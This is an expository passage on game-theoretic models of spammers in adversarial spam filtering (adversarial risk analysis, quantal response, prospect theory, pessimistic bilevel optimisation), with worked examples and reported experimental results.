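Naveiro and colleagues use a method called adversarial risk analysis. Their spammer still chooses whatever looks best, but the designer knows neither what the spammer wants nor what the spammer believes about the filter. The designer describes both with probability distributions and estimates q by simulation:

1. Train naive Bayes on untampered mail.
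2. Draw a spammer at random, with a gain from delivery, a loss from being blocked, a cost per change and a taste for risk.
3. For each possible disguise, draw the probability p that this spammer expects the filter to block it.
4. Find the disguise with the highest expected utility, p · U(blocked) + (1 − p) · U(delivered), where both utilities include the cost of the disguise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The share of draws in which the spammer turns x into x′ is the estimate of q(x → x′).

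The beliefs in step 3 are the hardest part. To guess what the filter will block, the spammer has to guess how the designer models spammers, which depends on what the designer thinks spammers believe, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress after its first step. They centre p on the filter's estimated probability that the disguised message is spam, and the designer chooses how widely p varies around it.

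They tested the method on Spambase, training on 75% of the mail and testing on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The simulated spammer gained 5 from delivery, lost 5 if blocked, and could add one word at a cost of 0.5. This spammer also knew exactly how likely the filter was to block each version. When both kinds of error counted equally, naive Bayes classified only 76.1% of the attacked mail correctly and missed half the spam, compared with 91.9% and 17.7% for the new filter. The new filter also blocked less legitimate mail, 1.9% compared with about 6.8% for naive Bayes. (The paper prints 68.0%, which is inconsistent with the accuracy it reports.)

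The new filter did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail, for the same reason as in 2004. Adding a word lowered the simulated spammer's utility by 0.5, while getting a message delivered instead of blocked raised it by 10, so the spammer altered almost every message.

Another test compared this filter with one built as if the spammer's beliefs were known. When the simulated spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed ones, the two filters performed about equally if the designer had assumed little uncertainty, but the new filter did worse if the designer had assumed too much. When the spammer's beliefs were far from the assumed ones, the older filter lost accuracy, while the new one stayed above 89% in every combination tested. The new filter's accuracy also stayed above 87% when the errors in belief followed a different distribution from the one the designer had assumed.

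These tests varied only the spammer's beliefs. The spammer's true gains, costs and taste for risk always equaled the averages of the designer's distributions, so the results don't show what happens when the designer misjudges what spammers want. The highest penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10, the lowest used in the 2004 experiments.

### When the spammer doesn't know the filter

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models people who are uncertain which rule will classify them. They share a prior, which gives a probability to each possible rule, and they maximise their chance of acceptance under this prior, minus the cost of changing their data. The designer uses one fixed rule and can narrow the prior by truthfully ruling out some of the others.

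In one of their examples, people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only those with at least 1.9 deserve to pass. Being accepted adds 1 to a person's utility, and raising their score subtracts the size of the increase. If everyone knows the rule, the designer's best option is to require a score of 2. Everyone who starts with a score of 1 or more then raises it to 2, and the rule classifies only 55% of people correctly.

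Suppose people believe that the threshold is 1.8 with 90% probability and 2 with 10% probability. Passing the stricter threshold as well adds only 0.1 to the expected gain, so moving from 1.8 to 2 isn't worth the cost of 0.2. People above 1.9 can reach 2 at a cost of less than 0.1, so they do. Nobody below 1.9 goes that far, and a threshold of 2 sorts everyone correctly.

A spammer can face the same choice. Suppose delivery is worth 20 in the three-word example, but the spammer thinks a stricter filter, with a gap of 15, may have replaced the usual one. Adding A and B costs 6 and passes only the usual filter. Adding A and C costs 9 and passes both. If the spammer assigns probability s to the stricter filter, adding A and B yields 20 · (1 − s) − 6 on average, while adding A and C yields 11. The spammer therefore chooses A and B if s is below 15%, so the designer has to estimate s to predict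 which words the spammer will add.

Uncertainty also makes the spammer's calculation harder. With n possible filters, the spammer could try to pass any of 2ⁿ sets of them. Cohen and colleagues assumed the spammer has a tool that finds the way to pass any chosen set with the least effort. They proved that finding the best disguise can still take on the order of 2ⁿ/√n uses of the tool. For linear filters with d features, about nᵈ uses are enough, but this is practical only if d is very small. A good approximation is much easier to find if, with each filter passed, the next one takes less effort to pass.

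A spammer's knowledge can also be out of date. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who respond to a weighted average of past rules instead of the current one. In the worst case, the designer makes many times more mistakes, and this multiple can grow as people give more weight to older rules. Other assumptions are possible, and Podimata (2025) notes in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* that no single model of partial information has become standard.

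### When the spammer follows a procedure

A spammer who can't compute the best disguise may follow a simpler procedure. A designer who knows the procedure can run it on each possible original to see what it produces. If the procedure involves no chance, q is again 0 or 1.

Suppose delivery is worth 8 in the three-word example. The greedy spammer, who picks words by gain per unit of cost, finds only A and C. Their cost is 9, more than delivery is worth, so the spammer sends the message unaltered. A filter built for this spammer sets q to 1 for the unaltered message and blocks it.

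The same filter also blocks a message that contains A and C. A greedy spammer who starts with only one of these words adds the other, and each of the two possible originals is 9 times as likely in spam as the message with both words. Including the message itself, the total is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19, which puts the odds at 8.5 times the threshold. A filter built for the optimal spammer would pass both this message and the undisguised one.

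If the procedure involves chance, the designer can run it repeatedly and count how often each result occurs. Suppose the spammer tests pairs of words in random order and uses the lowest-cost pair that passes, unless its cost exceeds 8. With one query, the spammer uses A and B, uses B and C, or sends the message unaltered, each with probability 1/3. With two queries, the probability of using A and B rises to 2/3, and that of using B and C stays at 1/3. With three queries, the spammer always finds A and B.

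The designer has to estimate which procedure spammers use and when they stop. Ke and colleagues fitted a model of such a procedure to their participants' edits. Even a rough limit, such as a maximum number of added words, means the filter has far fewer original messages to consider.

Modeling the spammer with a deterministic procedure makes the filter as brittle as assuming optimal play does. If a spammer skips one word on the list, the filter may assign zero probability to the resulting message being disguised spam.

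### When the spammer chooses inconsistently

People who have to say which of two lights is brighter seldom make mistakes when the difference is large, but they do little better than guess when it is tiny. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace models of random choice back to psychologists' attempts to explain such results. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought these models into game theory. In the usual version, called logit, the probability of choosing option a is:

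exp(λ · U(a)) / the sum of exp(λ · U(b)) over all options b

U is the utility of an option, and λ measures how strongly utility affects the choice. This formula follows if the player adds a separate random error from a particular bell-like distribution to each utility, then picks the option with the highest total. The errors can represent miscalculation or motives that the model leaves out.

Suppose delivery is worth 8 and the spammer considers four options: the three pairs of words and sending the message unchanged. With λ = 1, the exponentials for utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1 are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 11.48, gives the probabilities in the λ = 1 column.

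| Option | Utility | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add A and B | 2 | 25% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| Add B and C | 1 | 25% | 24% | 5% | 0% |
| Send unchanged | 0 | 25% | 9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Add A and C | −1 | 25% | 3% | 0.01% | 0% |

At λ = 0 the spammer chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response. The probabilities depend only on differences in utility. If delivery were worth 20 instead of 8, the relative probabilities of the three disguises would stay the same, but at λ = 1 the spammer would send the message unchanged less than one time in a million.

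A designer who knows the utilities can estimate λ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed choices most probable. For example, if 73% of spammers choosing between A+B and B+C choose A+B, λ is about 1, because the odds of 73 to 27 are close to e.

The next table shows how each model of the spammer changes the filter's decision when delivery is worth 8. Each figure is the odds of spam divided by the threshold, so the filter blocks a message if the figure is above 1. All three spammers respond to plain naive Bayes and consider only disguises with no unnecessary words.

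| Words in the message | Plain naive Bayes | Optimal spammer | Greedy spammer | Quantal response, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 90 | 9.0 | 62 |
| B and C | 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 28 |
| A and C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| None of the three | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.24 |

The filter based on quantal response blocks all three disguises, including A and C, which an optimal spammer would never use. It still passes the undisguised message, because only 9% of spammers who start with that message send it unchanged. No value of λ would change this decision, because even a spammer who chooses at random sends the message unchanged only 25% of the time, and the filter would block it only if that figure were above 37%.

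The result depends heavily on which options the designer includes. Suppose the model included another 1,000 disguises, each with a cost of 10 and a utility of −2. Each would be unlikely on its own, but together they would account for 92% of choices at λ = 1. A spammer facing a real filter has far more than 1,000 bad disguises available, so the designer needs a realistic list of the disguises spammers consider, as well as an estimate of λ.

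Spammers may also differ in λ. If half of them choose at random and half choose perfectly, 62.5% use A and B, which is close to the 64% for λ = 1. But 12.5% use A and C, about four times the share at λ = 1. A designer who fits a single λ to the most common disguise would therefore expect too few spammers to use the worst ones. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer study such differences between players in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. In one version of their model, each player also underestimates how carefully the others choose, much as the spammer of 2004 underestimates the filter's designer.

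In McKelvey and Palfrey's full solution, quantal response equilibrium, both players choose in this noisy way and expect each other to do so. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors shrink. With larger errors, the two can be very different. Goeree and colleagues mention the traveller's dilemma, in which two people each claim a sum of money and the lower claimant gets a bonus. For some payoffs, both people claim the lowest amount allowed in the Nash equilibrium, while almost all claims are at the top of the range in the logit equilibrium.

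A spam filter applies its rule without such errors, so the designer may need to model only the spammer as noisy. The errors can also be in how the spammer perceives the rule. In the noisy response model from *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021), people respond perfectly to a slightly wrong version of it.

### When the spammer misjudges gains and costs

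Spammers may also choose consistently but misjudge their options. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) studies people who misjudge how much each feature counts. Some make no changes because they wrongly believe they already pass or that passing would cost too much. Others make changes that are unnecessary or don't get them through. In the three-word example, a spammer who thinks C lowers the score by 10 would add only C, at a cost of 5, and end up 1 point short.

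Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, base their model on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people depart from rational choice under risk. It has three parts:

- **Loss aversion.** Losses and effort count for more than gains of the same size, by a factor κ that is 2.25 by default. A disguise that costs 6 then feels as if it costs 13.5, which is too much if delivery is worth 8 but not if it is worth 20.
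- **Probability distortion.** People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With the default setting, they treat a 5% chance as about 11% and an 80% chance as about 68%.
- **Reference bias.** People judge an outcome against a rough idea of their own chances, r, which the model rounds to a few levels such as 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

The model combines them as follows, where p is the chance of acceptance, w is the distorted probability and m sets the scale of costs:

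perceived utility = w(p) · (1 − r)^0.8 − 2.25 · w(1 − p) · r^0.7 − 2.25 · m · cost^0.7

Going from certain rejection to certain acceptance is worth 1 to someone who expects to fail (r = 0). It is worth about 2.2 to someone with r = 0.8, mostly because that person would feel rejection as a loss. People far from passing are therefore more likely to give up.

The designer simulates these responses and trains the filter on the altered data. Lv and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on several datasets, including Spambase. The table shows accuracy on Spambase against three groups of simulated senders.

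| Filter trained for | Rational senders | Biased senders | 20% rational, 80% biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational senders | 83.9% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| Biased senders | 82.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 79.2% and 85.7% for the mixed group, which doesn't affect the comparison. The full model reached 78.9% accuracy on credit and payment data. Removing any one of its three parts reduced this to between 77.5% and 77.8%, so no single part was responsible for most of the improvement.

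The biased senders in these tests followed the same theory as the filter's model, with settings that varied slightly between groups. The results show how much a designer gains from having the right theory, but they are not evidence that spammers behave this way.

Data from people provide better evidence. Lv and colleagues used responses to hiring and medical treatment tasks from the 2024 study of misjudged features. Compared with a rational model, theirs raised accuracy from 68.4% to 79.8% for hiring and from 71.9% to 78.3% for treatment. It also reduced the average error in predicting people's changes by half for hiring and by about a third for treatment. However, the participants were not spammers, and a bulk mailer makes the same choice repeatedly and can see the average result, which may reduce such biases.

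The designer has to estimate κ and the other settings from pairs of original and altered data. Lv and colleagues do this with the logit formula and a limited list of possible changes, so their method also assumes that the spammer's choices are somewhat inconsistent. It is unclear how precisely the data determine the settings. When 60% of the simulated agents were rational, which corresponds to κ = 1, the estimates of κ were between 2.03 and 2.15.

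### Can these models be wrong?

If a model is flexible enough to fit any behaviour, a good fit is not evidence for it. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response is this flexible if the random errors can have any distribution. This remains true if the model requires the errors for different options to be either independent or identically distributed, but not both.

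An example from Goeree and colleagues shows how this works. Suppose a spammer can choose either A and B, which is worth 2, or B and C, which is worth 1. The spammer judges the first option correctly but misjudges the second by +2 with 90% probability and by −18 with 10% probability. The average error is zero, yet nine times out of ten the worse disguise seems worth 3, so the spammer chooses it. The model can therefore "explain" a strong preference for the worse option.

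Goeree and colleagues respond by restricting the choice probabilities directly. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, the probabilities must change smoothly with utility, an option must become more likely as its utility rises, and better options must be more likely than worse ones. The last condition rules out the example.

The logit version is much stricter, because once the utilities are fixed it has only λ to adjust. In the earlier example, the utilities are one unit apart, so each option must be less likely than the next better one by the same factor. If 64% of spammers used A and B, 9% used B and C and 24% sent the message unchanged, no λ would fit these shares. Haile and colleagues cite an experiment on simple two-player games in which the logit version didn't fit the data when both players had to share one λ. The researchers then proposed a separate λ for each player,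 which restored some of the flexibility.

Spam poses a further difficulty because nobody knows the spammers' utilities, whereas the experimenter sets the payoffs in a laboratory game. Haile and colleagues cite Steven Berry's earlier result that, for any distribution of errors and any pattern of choices, some set of utilities reproduces that pattern. A designer who infers both the spammers' costs and their inconsistency from the same choices can therefore make even the logit version fit perfectly.

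The solution is to test predictions about how behaviour changes. Haile and colleagues suggest keeping the distribution of errors the same across related games. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a test that does not require choosing a particular distribution. In its simplest form, the test multiplies the change in each option's utility by the change in the probability of choosing it, then adds up the results. If the model is right, the total can't be negative.

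A filter's designer can apply this test without knowing what each disguise costs. Suppose the designer changes the filter so that the two disguises containing A no longer work. The utility of each falls by the value of delivery, and the utilities of the other two options stay the same. If spammers who knew about the change then used the disguises containing A more often, no model with a fixed distribution of errors could explain it.

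## What does a filter lose by assuming the wrong kind of spammer?

A clumsy spammer can get past a filter that stops an expert. A designer who has no data on spammers may still plan for an optimal one, assuming that a less capable spammer can only do less damage. That assumption is provably true in some games, but it doesn't hold in spam filtering.

### When planning for the strongest opponent is safe

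Let u(f, s) be the filter's utility when the designer plays f and the spammer plays s. The maximin strategy, f*, is the one with the best worst case. Its guaranteed result is:

v = the minimum of u(f*, s) over every strategy s

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an optimal spammer responds to f* by minimizing u, and the filter gets v. Because v is the minimum, any other strategy s′ gives u(f*, s′) ≥ v, so the filter does at least as well against every weaker spammer. Zero-sum games are therefore an exception to Dalvi and colleagues' statement that when an opponent does not play optimally, "standard game theory gives no guidance on how to play".

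The proof covers the maximin strategy only. A filter that is a best response to an optimal spammer may have no such guarantee, even in a zero-sum game. A small game from *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) shows the difference. With one choice of its payoffs, and with the players recast as a designer and a spammer, the designer's gains are:

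| | Spammer uses tactic 1 | Spammer uses tactic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Filter 2 | 1 | 0 |

The maximin strategy is to use filter 1 with probability 2/3, which earns 1/3 on average against either tactic. The optimal spammer uses tactic 1 with probability 1/3. Always using filter 1 also earns 1/3 on average against that spammer, so it is a best response. But it earns nothing against a less careful spammer who always uses tactic 1. The 2004 filter is also a best response to one predicted strategy.

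Spam filtering is not zero-sum either. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) lists the 2004 model among zero-sum games, although in that model only the filter loses when it blocks a legitimate message. The paper also repeats Brückner and Scheffer's example of a fraudster whose profit from stolen account details is not simply the reverse of a filter's success rate.

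If the game isn't zero-sum, a spammer's mistake can hurt both players. Suppose delivery is worth 20 to the spammer and the cheapest disguise costs 21. A rational spammer sends the original message, and the filter blocks it. A spammer who underestimates the cost uses the disguise and gets through, at a net loss of 1. With the utilities from 2004, that mistake also lowers the filter's utility from +1 to −1. The maximin strategy still guarantees the filter a minimum utility, but that minimum is calculated for a spammer who wants only to harm the filter, whatever the expense. Preparing for that spammer can mean blocking a lot of legitimate mail.

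### The greedy spammer gets through

In the three-word example with delivery worth 20, the optimal spammer adds A and B at a cost of 6, while the greedy spammer adds A and C at a cost of 9. Plain naive Bayes lets both altered messages through.

For a message with A and C, the 2004 filter has three possible originals to consider:

- The message with only A has a gap of 1, and its cheapest disguise adds B.
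- The message with only C also has a gap of 1, and its cheapest disguise also adds B.
- The message with neither word has a gap of 10, and its cheapest disguise adds A and B.

None of them leads to A and C, so the filter adds nothing to the naive Bayes estimate. It puts the odds of spam at 0.45 times the threshold and lets the message through. It blocks A and B, where the odds are 90 times the threshold. The greedy spammer therefore makes a profit of 11, while the optimal one pays 6 for a disguise that the filter blocks.

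A filter that assumed a greedy spammer would block A and C, which the 2004 filter passes. A greedy spammer turns all three originals into that message, and they are 9, 9 and 81 times as likely in spam as the message itself. Counting the message itself as 1, the total is 100, which puts the odds of spam at about 45 times the threshold. Because no greedy spammer would produce B and C, the same filter would pass that message, which the 2004 filter blocks.

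### How brittle exact best response is

Jagadeesan and colleagues studied what happens when everyone in a population responds perfectly to a classifier. Suppose a filter passes messages whose legitimacy score reaches a threshold. Each sender either raises the score exactly to the threshold or leaves it alone, because going further wastes effort and stopping short achieves nothing. The scores should therefore pile up at the threshold, with an empty band just below it. The band remains even if raising a score takes more effort for some senders than for others. It also remains if senders respond only approximately, since they may overshoot the threshold but never stop short of it when they raise a score.

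Real data seldom look like this. American lenders in 2003 commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best loans, yet the distribution of scores has no jump there. New York's school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks while teachers could adjust their own students' grades, and the jumps disappeared after grading reforms. So perfect responses do occur when people know the rule exactly and fully control the result. In a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, an app paid people if it guessed they had a high income. People who saw the app's formula mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts, while those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction. None of this evidence concerns email, and a spammer usually can't land exactly on the threshold when the filter records only whether each word appears.

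The assumption also makes retraining unstable. Suppose a small share of senders never change their messages. After everyone else has moved up to the threshold, only their messages are left just below it. If the threshold is strict, most of these are legitimate, so the retrained filter lowers it to let them in. The other senders, including many spammers, then move to the new threshold, and the next retraining raises it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, in their one-dimensional model, a stable threshold exists if everybody adapts or if nobody does, but not for any mixture of the two. The swings are largest when almost everybody adapts, so even a tiny departure from the assumption causes them.

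A third result concerns the cost to legitimate senders. Among all models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth, and nobody loses acceptance when the threshold becomes more lenient, exact best response leads to the strictest optimal threshold. An invented example shows why that can be a mistake. Suppose a filter receives 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages, and only spammers adapt:

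| Threshold | Legitimate messages blocked | Spam passed if nobody adapts | Spam passed if everyone adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Strict | 20 | 0 | 5 |

If a share s of spammers adapt, the usual threshold makes 10 + 30s errors and the strict one makes 20 + 5s, so the strict threshold is better only if more than 40% of spammers adapt. If blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as passing spam, the strict threshold is never better.

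### Noisy response

Jagadeesan and colleagues' noisy response model avoids these problems. Each sender sees the filter's weights with random errors drawn from a bell curve, so some senders stop short and others overshoot, which smooths out the pile-up and the empty band. Stable thresholds exist again, even if some senders never adapt. Adding the noise directly to senders' responses would also smooth the distribution, but it could have them put more effort into a change than acceptance is worth.

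Suppose the spammer in the three-word example knows every word's effect but misjudges the threshold, with a standard deviation of 2 points. In 31% of cases, the gap seems to be 9 points or less, so the spammer adds only A and falls 1 point short. In 38%, it seems to be between 9 and 11, so the spammer adds A and B. In the remaining 31%, it seems larger, so the spammer adds A and C. A filter designed for this spammer puts the odds that a message with A and C is spam at 14 times the threshold and blocks it. It still passes the original message, because a spammer this well informed almost never thinks that the original will get through.

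The designer has to estimate the size of the errors. If the true variance is σ² and the estimate is τ², Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the mistake raises the filter's error rate by at most:

√( m · |σ² − τ²| / min(σ², τ²) )

where m is the number of features. With one feature and a variance that is wrong by 1%, the limit is 10 percentage points. With 500 features it is more than 200 points, so it says nothing. Keeping it to 10 points would require the variance to be right to within 0.002%. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem gives a designer of word-based filters little assurance.

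### What the hedges cost in the example

A designer who doubts any single prediction can prepare for several kinds of spammer at once. The next table compares such filters on the four versions of the spam message. The last column shows how many legitimate messages each filter blocks, among those that match this spam except for the three words. As before, about 21% of legitimate messages contain A, 12% contain B and 21% contain C.

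| The filter expects | None of the words | A and B | B and C | A and C | Legitimate look-alikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguises | blocks | passes | passes | passes | 91% |
| Optimal spammers | passes | blocks | blocks | passes | 4% |
| Greedy spammers | passes | blocks | passes | blocks | 6% |
| Half optimal, half greedy | passes | blocks | blocks | blocks | 8% |
| Noisy spammers | passes | blocks | blocks | blocks | 23% |
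| 30% optimal, 30% greedy, 40% who change nothing | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks | 62% |
| Any affordable change, or none | blocks | blocks | blocks | blocks | 100% |

These look-alikes are a small part of all legitimate mail, so the percentages don't measure a filter's overall error rate. They show how much each extra precaution increases the share of look-alikes blocked. Covering both optimal and greedy spammers increases it only slightly. The noisy model blocks more because some of its spammers stop after adding A, so every look-alike that contains only A becomes suspect. Catching undisguised spam blocks many more, because more than half the look-alikes contain none of the three words.

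Mixing spammer types also requires less precision than the noisy model's theorem suggests. The filter blocks A and C once the designer thinks that more than 1.2% of spammers are greedy, because the possible originals are together 99 times as likely in spam as the message itself. A rough guess at the share is therefore enough. For the undisguised message, though, the decision changes at 37%, so the designer needs evidence about how many spammers don't bother with a disguise. Adversarial risk analysis and quantal response also allow for more than one possibility, the first in the spammer's beliefs and the second in the spammer's choices.

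### Guarding against every affordable disguise

The last row of the table covers methods that require no assumption about how the spammer chooses, several of which Podimata describes. Chen, Liu and Podimata assume only that nobody moves a message further than a distance δ. The original of any message that arrives must then lie within δ of it, so the filter can calculate how the message would have fared under rules whose boundaries are not too close. Zhang and Conitzer replace each altered message with the worst original it could have come from. Lechner and Urner count an error whenever the sender of a blocked message could change it into one that passes, even if the sender would never do so.

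That last rule shows how a filter can harm legitimate mail. If a spammer can change a spam message into a legitimate one, every filter will make an error on the pair. It either passes the legitimate message, which the spammer can then imitate, or blocks mail it should have let through. The wider the range of changes the designer allows for, the more such pairs there are.

The designer can also be wrong about the spammer's costs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that Brückner and Scheffer's game assumes the designer knows the adversary's costs and options perfectly. Podimata reports that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that a designer who commits to a single cost function has no useful general guarantee unless that function is exactly right. Their algorithm instead minimises the worst error over a family of cost functions, and its distance from the best such filter after T steps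 is roughly proportional to 1/√T. Hardt and colleagues' filter did tolerate wrong costs on the Apontador reviews. This is consistent with the theorem, since the lack of a general guarantee doesn't rule out good results on one dataset.

The usual theory makes a small assumption that can matter, which is that a sender who can't get a message accepted will leave it unchanged. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* examines what happens when such a sender may change the message anyway. The filter then can't tell from a blocked message what the original was. In the worst case, the number of mistakes it makes while learning grows by a factor of about k, where k is the largest number of originals that can turn into the same message. In the earlier example of a 100-word message with up to two added words, k was 5,051. The bound applies to filters that learn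 without randomising, and ordinary mail may be much easier than the worst case. The bound also counts both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show how much legitimate mail the filter would block.

### Pessimism about ties

Pessimistic two-level optimisation is a narrower hedge. The designer still assumes that the spammer finds a best response, but if several are equally good, the designer expects the one that hurts the filter most:

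choose the weights w that minimise the maximum of loss(w, X), over all X in S(w)

S(w) is the set of the spammer's best responses to w. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the penalty on squared distance leaves only one best response, so pessimism changes nothing. Pessimism matters when best responses tie. If C cost 4 in the three-word example instead of 5, the pair A and B would tie with the pair B and C, and the designer would prepare for whichever was worse. But the greedy spammer's disguise, A and C, would cost 8, which isn't optimal, so a designer with this kind of pessimism would still ignore it.

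Benfield and colleagues' 2024 model drops the penalty for changes. Its simulated spammer generates new spam with the sole aim of getting it past the filter. They trained filters on the earliest 2,000 of 68,338 emails dating from 1993 to 2007 and tested them on later years. Up to 2001, the pessimistic filter was generally worse than ordinary logistic regression. It did better in later years, when the mail had changed more. It worked best when the generated spam amounted to 5% or 7.5% of the spam in the training data. At 25%, the highest level they tried, it did worst in every year but one.

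A model that puts no limit on how the spammer alters a message can also produce nonsense. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that warns of a compromised account. Rewording it to say that the account is "in danger" gets it past the paper's small test filter, and the new version scores 0.992 on a standard measure of similarity, where identical texts score 1. A string of random letters evades the filter even more successfully, but it scores only 0.735 and would be useless to the spammer. The paper's model therefore requires each altered message to stay above a minimum similarity.

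The researchers tried minimums of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, each from 100 random starting points. The loosest minimum, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median results on real mail, so a designer who assumes spammers have too much freedom gets a worse filter. The restricted model also gave much more consistent results than the unrestricted one, although its best filters were only slightly better. The comparison of best filters is somewhat generous, because the researchers picked the best settings separately for each test year, which a designer can't do in advance.

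Neither study reports how much legitimate mail the filters blocked. Both use a score called P4, which treats missed spam and blocked legitimate mail alike. With 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages, a filter that misses 10 spam messages and blocks 2 legitimate ones gets the same score as one that misses 2 and blocks 10.

A later study, *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026), trained filters on 500 emails from one collection and tested them on four. Its model penalizes a spammer only for changes along the 100 main directions in which the training mail varies. All other changes carry no penalty, so the spammer has many equally good options and pessimism has a real effect. The paper reports accuracy and an F-measure, which, judging by the figures, must refer to legitimate mail. Combining these with the message counts in *A Single-Loop Gradient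 Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) gives approximate shares of legitimate mail blocked. The table covers filters trained on the TREC 2007 collection with either hinge loss, as in an SVM, or cross-entropy, as in logistic regression.

| Training | Accuracy on TREC 2007 | Legitimate mail blocked | Accuracy on Ling-Spam | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
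| Hinge, ordinary | 97.7% | 5–7% | 16.6% | nearly all |
| Hinge, pessimistic | 93.7% | about 18% | 50.5% | about 60% |
| Cross-entropy, ordinary | 95.7% | about 13% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Cross-entropy, pessimistic | 98.1% | under 6% | 64.6% | about 35% |

Pessimistic training roughly tripled the legitimate mail blocked on the filter's own collection with hinge loss, but cut it by at least half with cross-entropy. On Ling-Spam it helped with both losses, though all of these filters would be unusable there. For all four training collections and both losses, it raised the average accuracy over the four test sets. These gains show that pessimistic filters transfer better to unfamiliar mail, but they are only indirect evidence about evasion, because the test mail came from other sources and was not written in response to these filters.

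### Human attackers in security games

Experiments on security games have compared plans based on models of human behaviour with more cautious ones. In these games, a defender spreads a few guards over several targets, and a person who knows roughly how likely each target is to be guarded chooses one to attack. In *Robust Solutions to Stackelberg Games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested several plans on 218 people. A plan that allowed for attackers making slightly suboptimal choices and misreading the probabilities earned the defender more than one that assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

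Later experiments disagreed about how much the defender should try to predict. Pita and colleagues (2012) found that a plan that only limited the damage from an attacker's mistakes did better than the leading plan based on quantal response. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) reversed that result in experiments with 547 people. They kept quantal response but replaced the attacker's assumed utility with one fitted to how people weighed guards, rewards and penalties. A behavioural model can therefore beat a cautious plan, but may not if it is poorly fitted.

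The comparison applies only partly to spam. The attackers in these games chose among a handful of targets with known payoffs, whereas a spammer can disguise a message in countless ways. The games also have no legitimate traffic, so a cautious plan can waste guards but doesn't risk blocking legitimate messages, as a cautious spam filter does.
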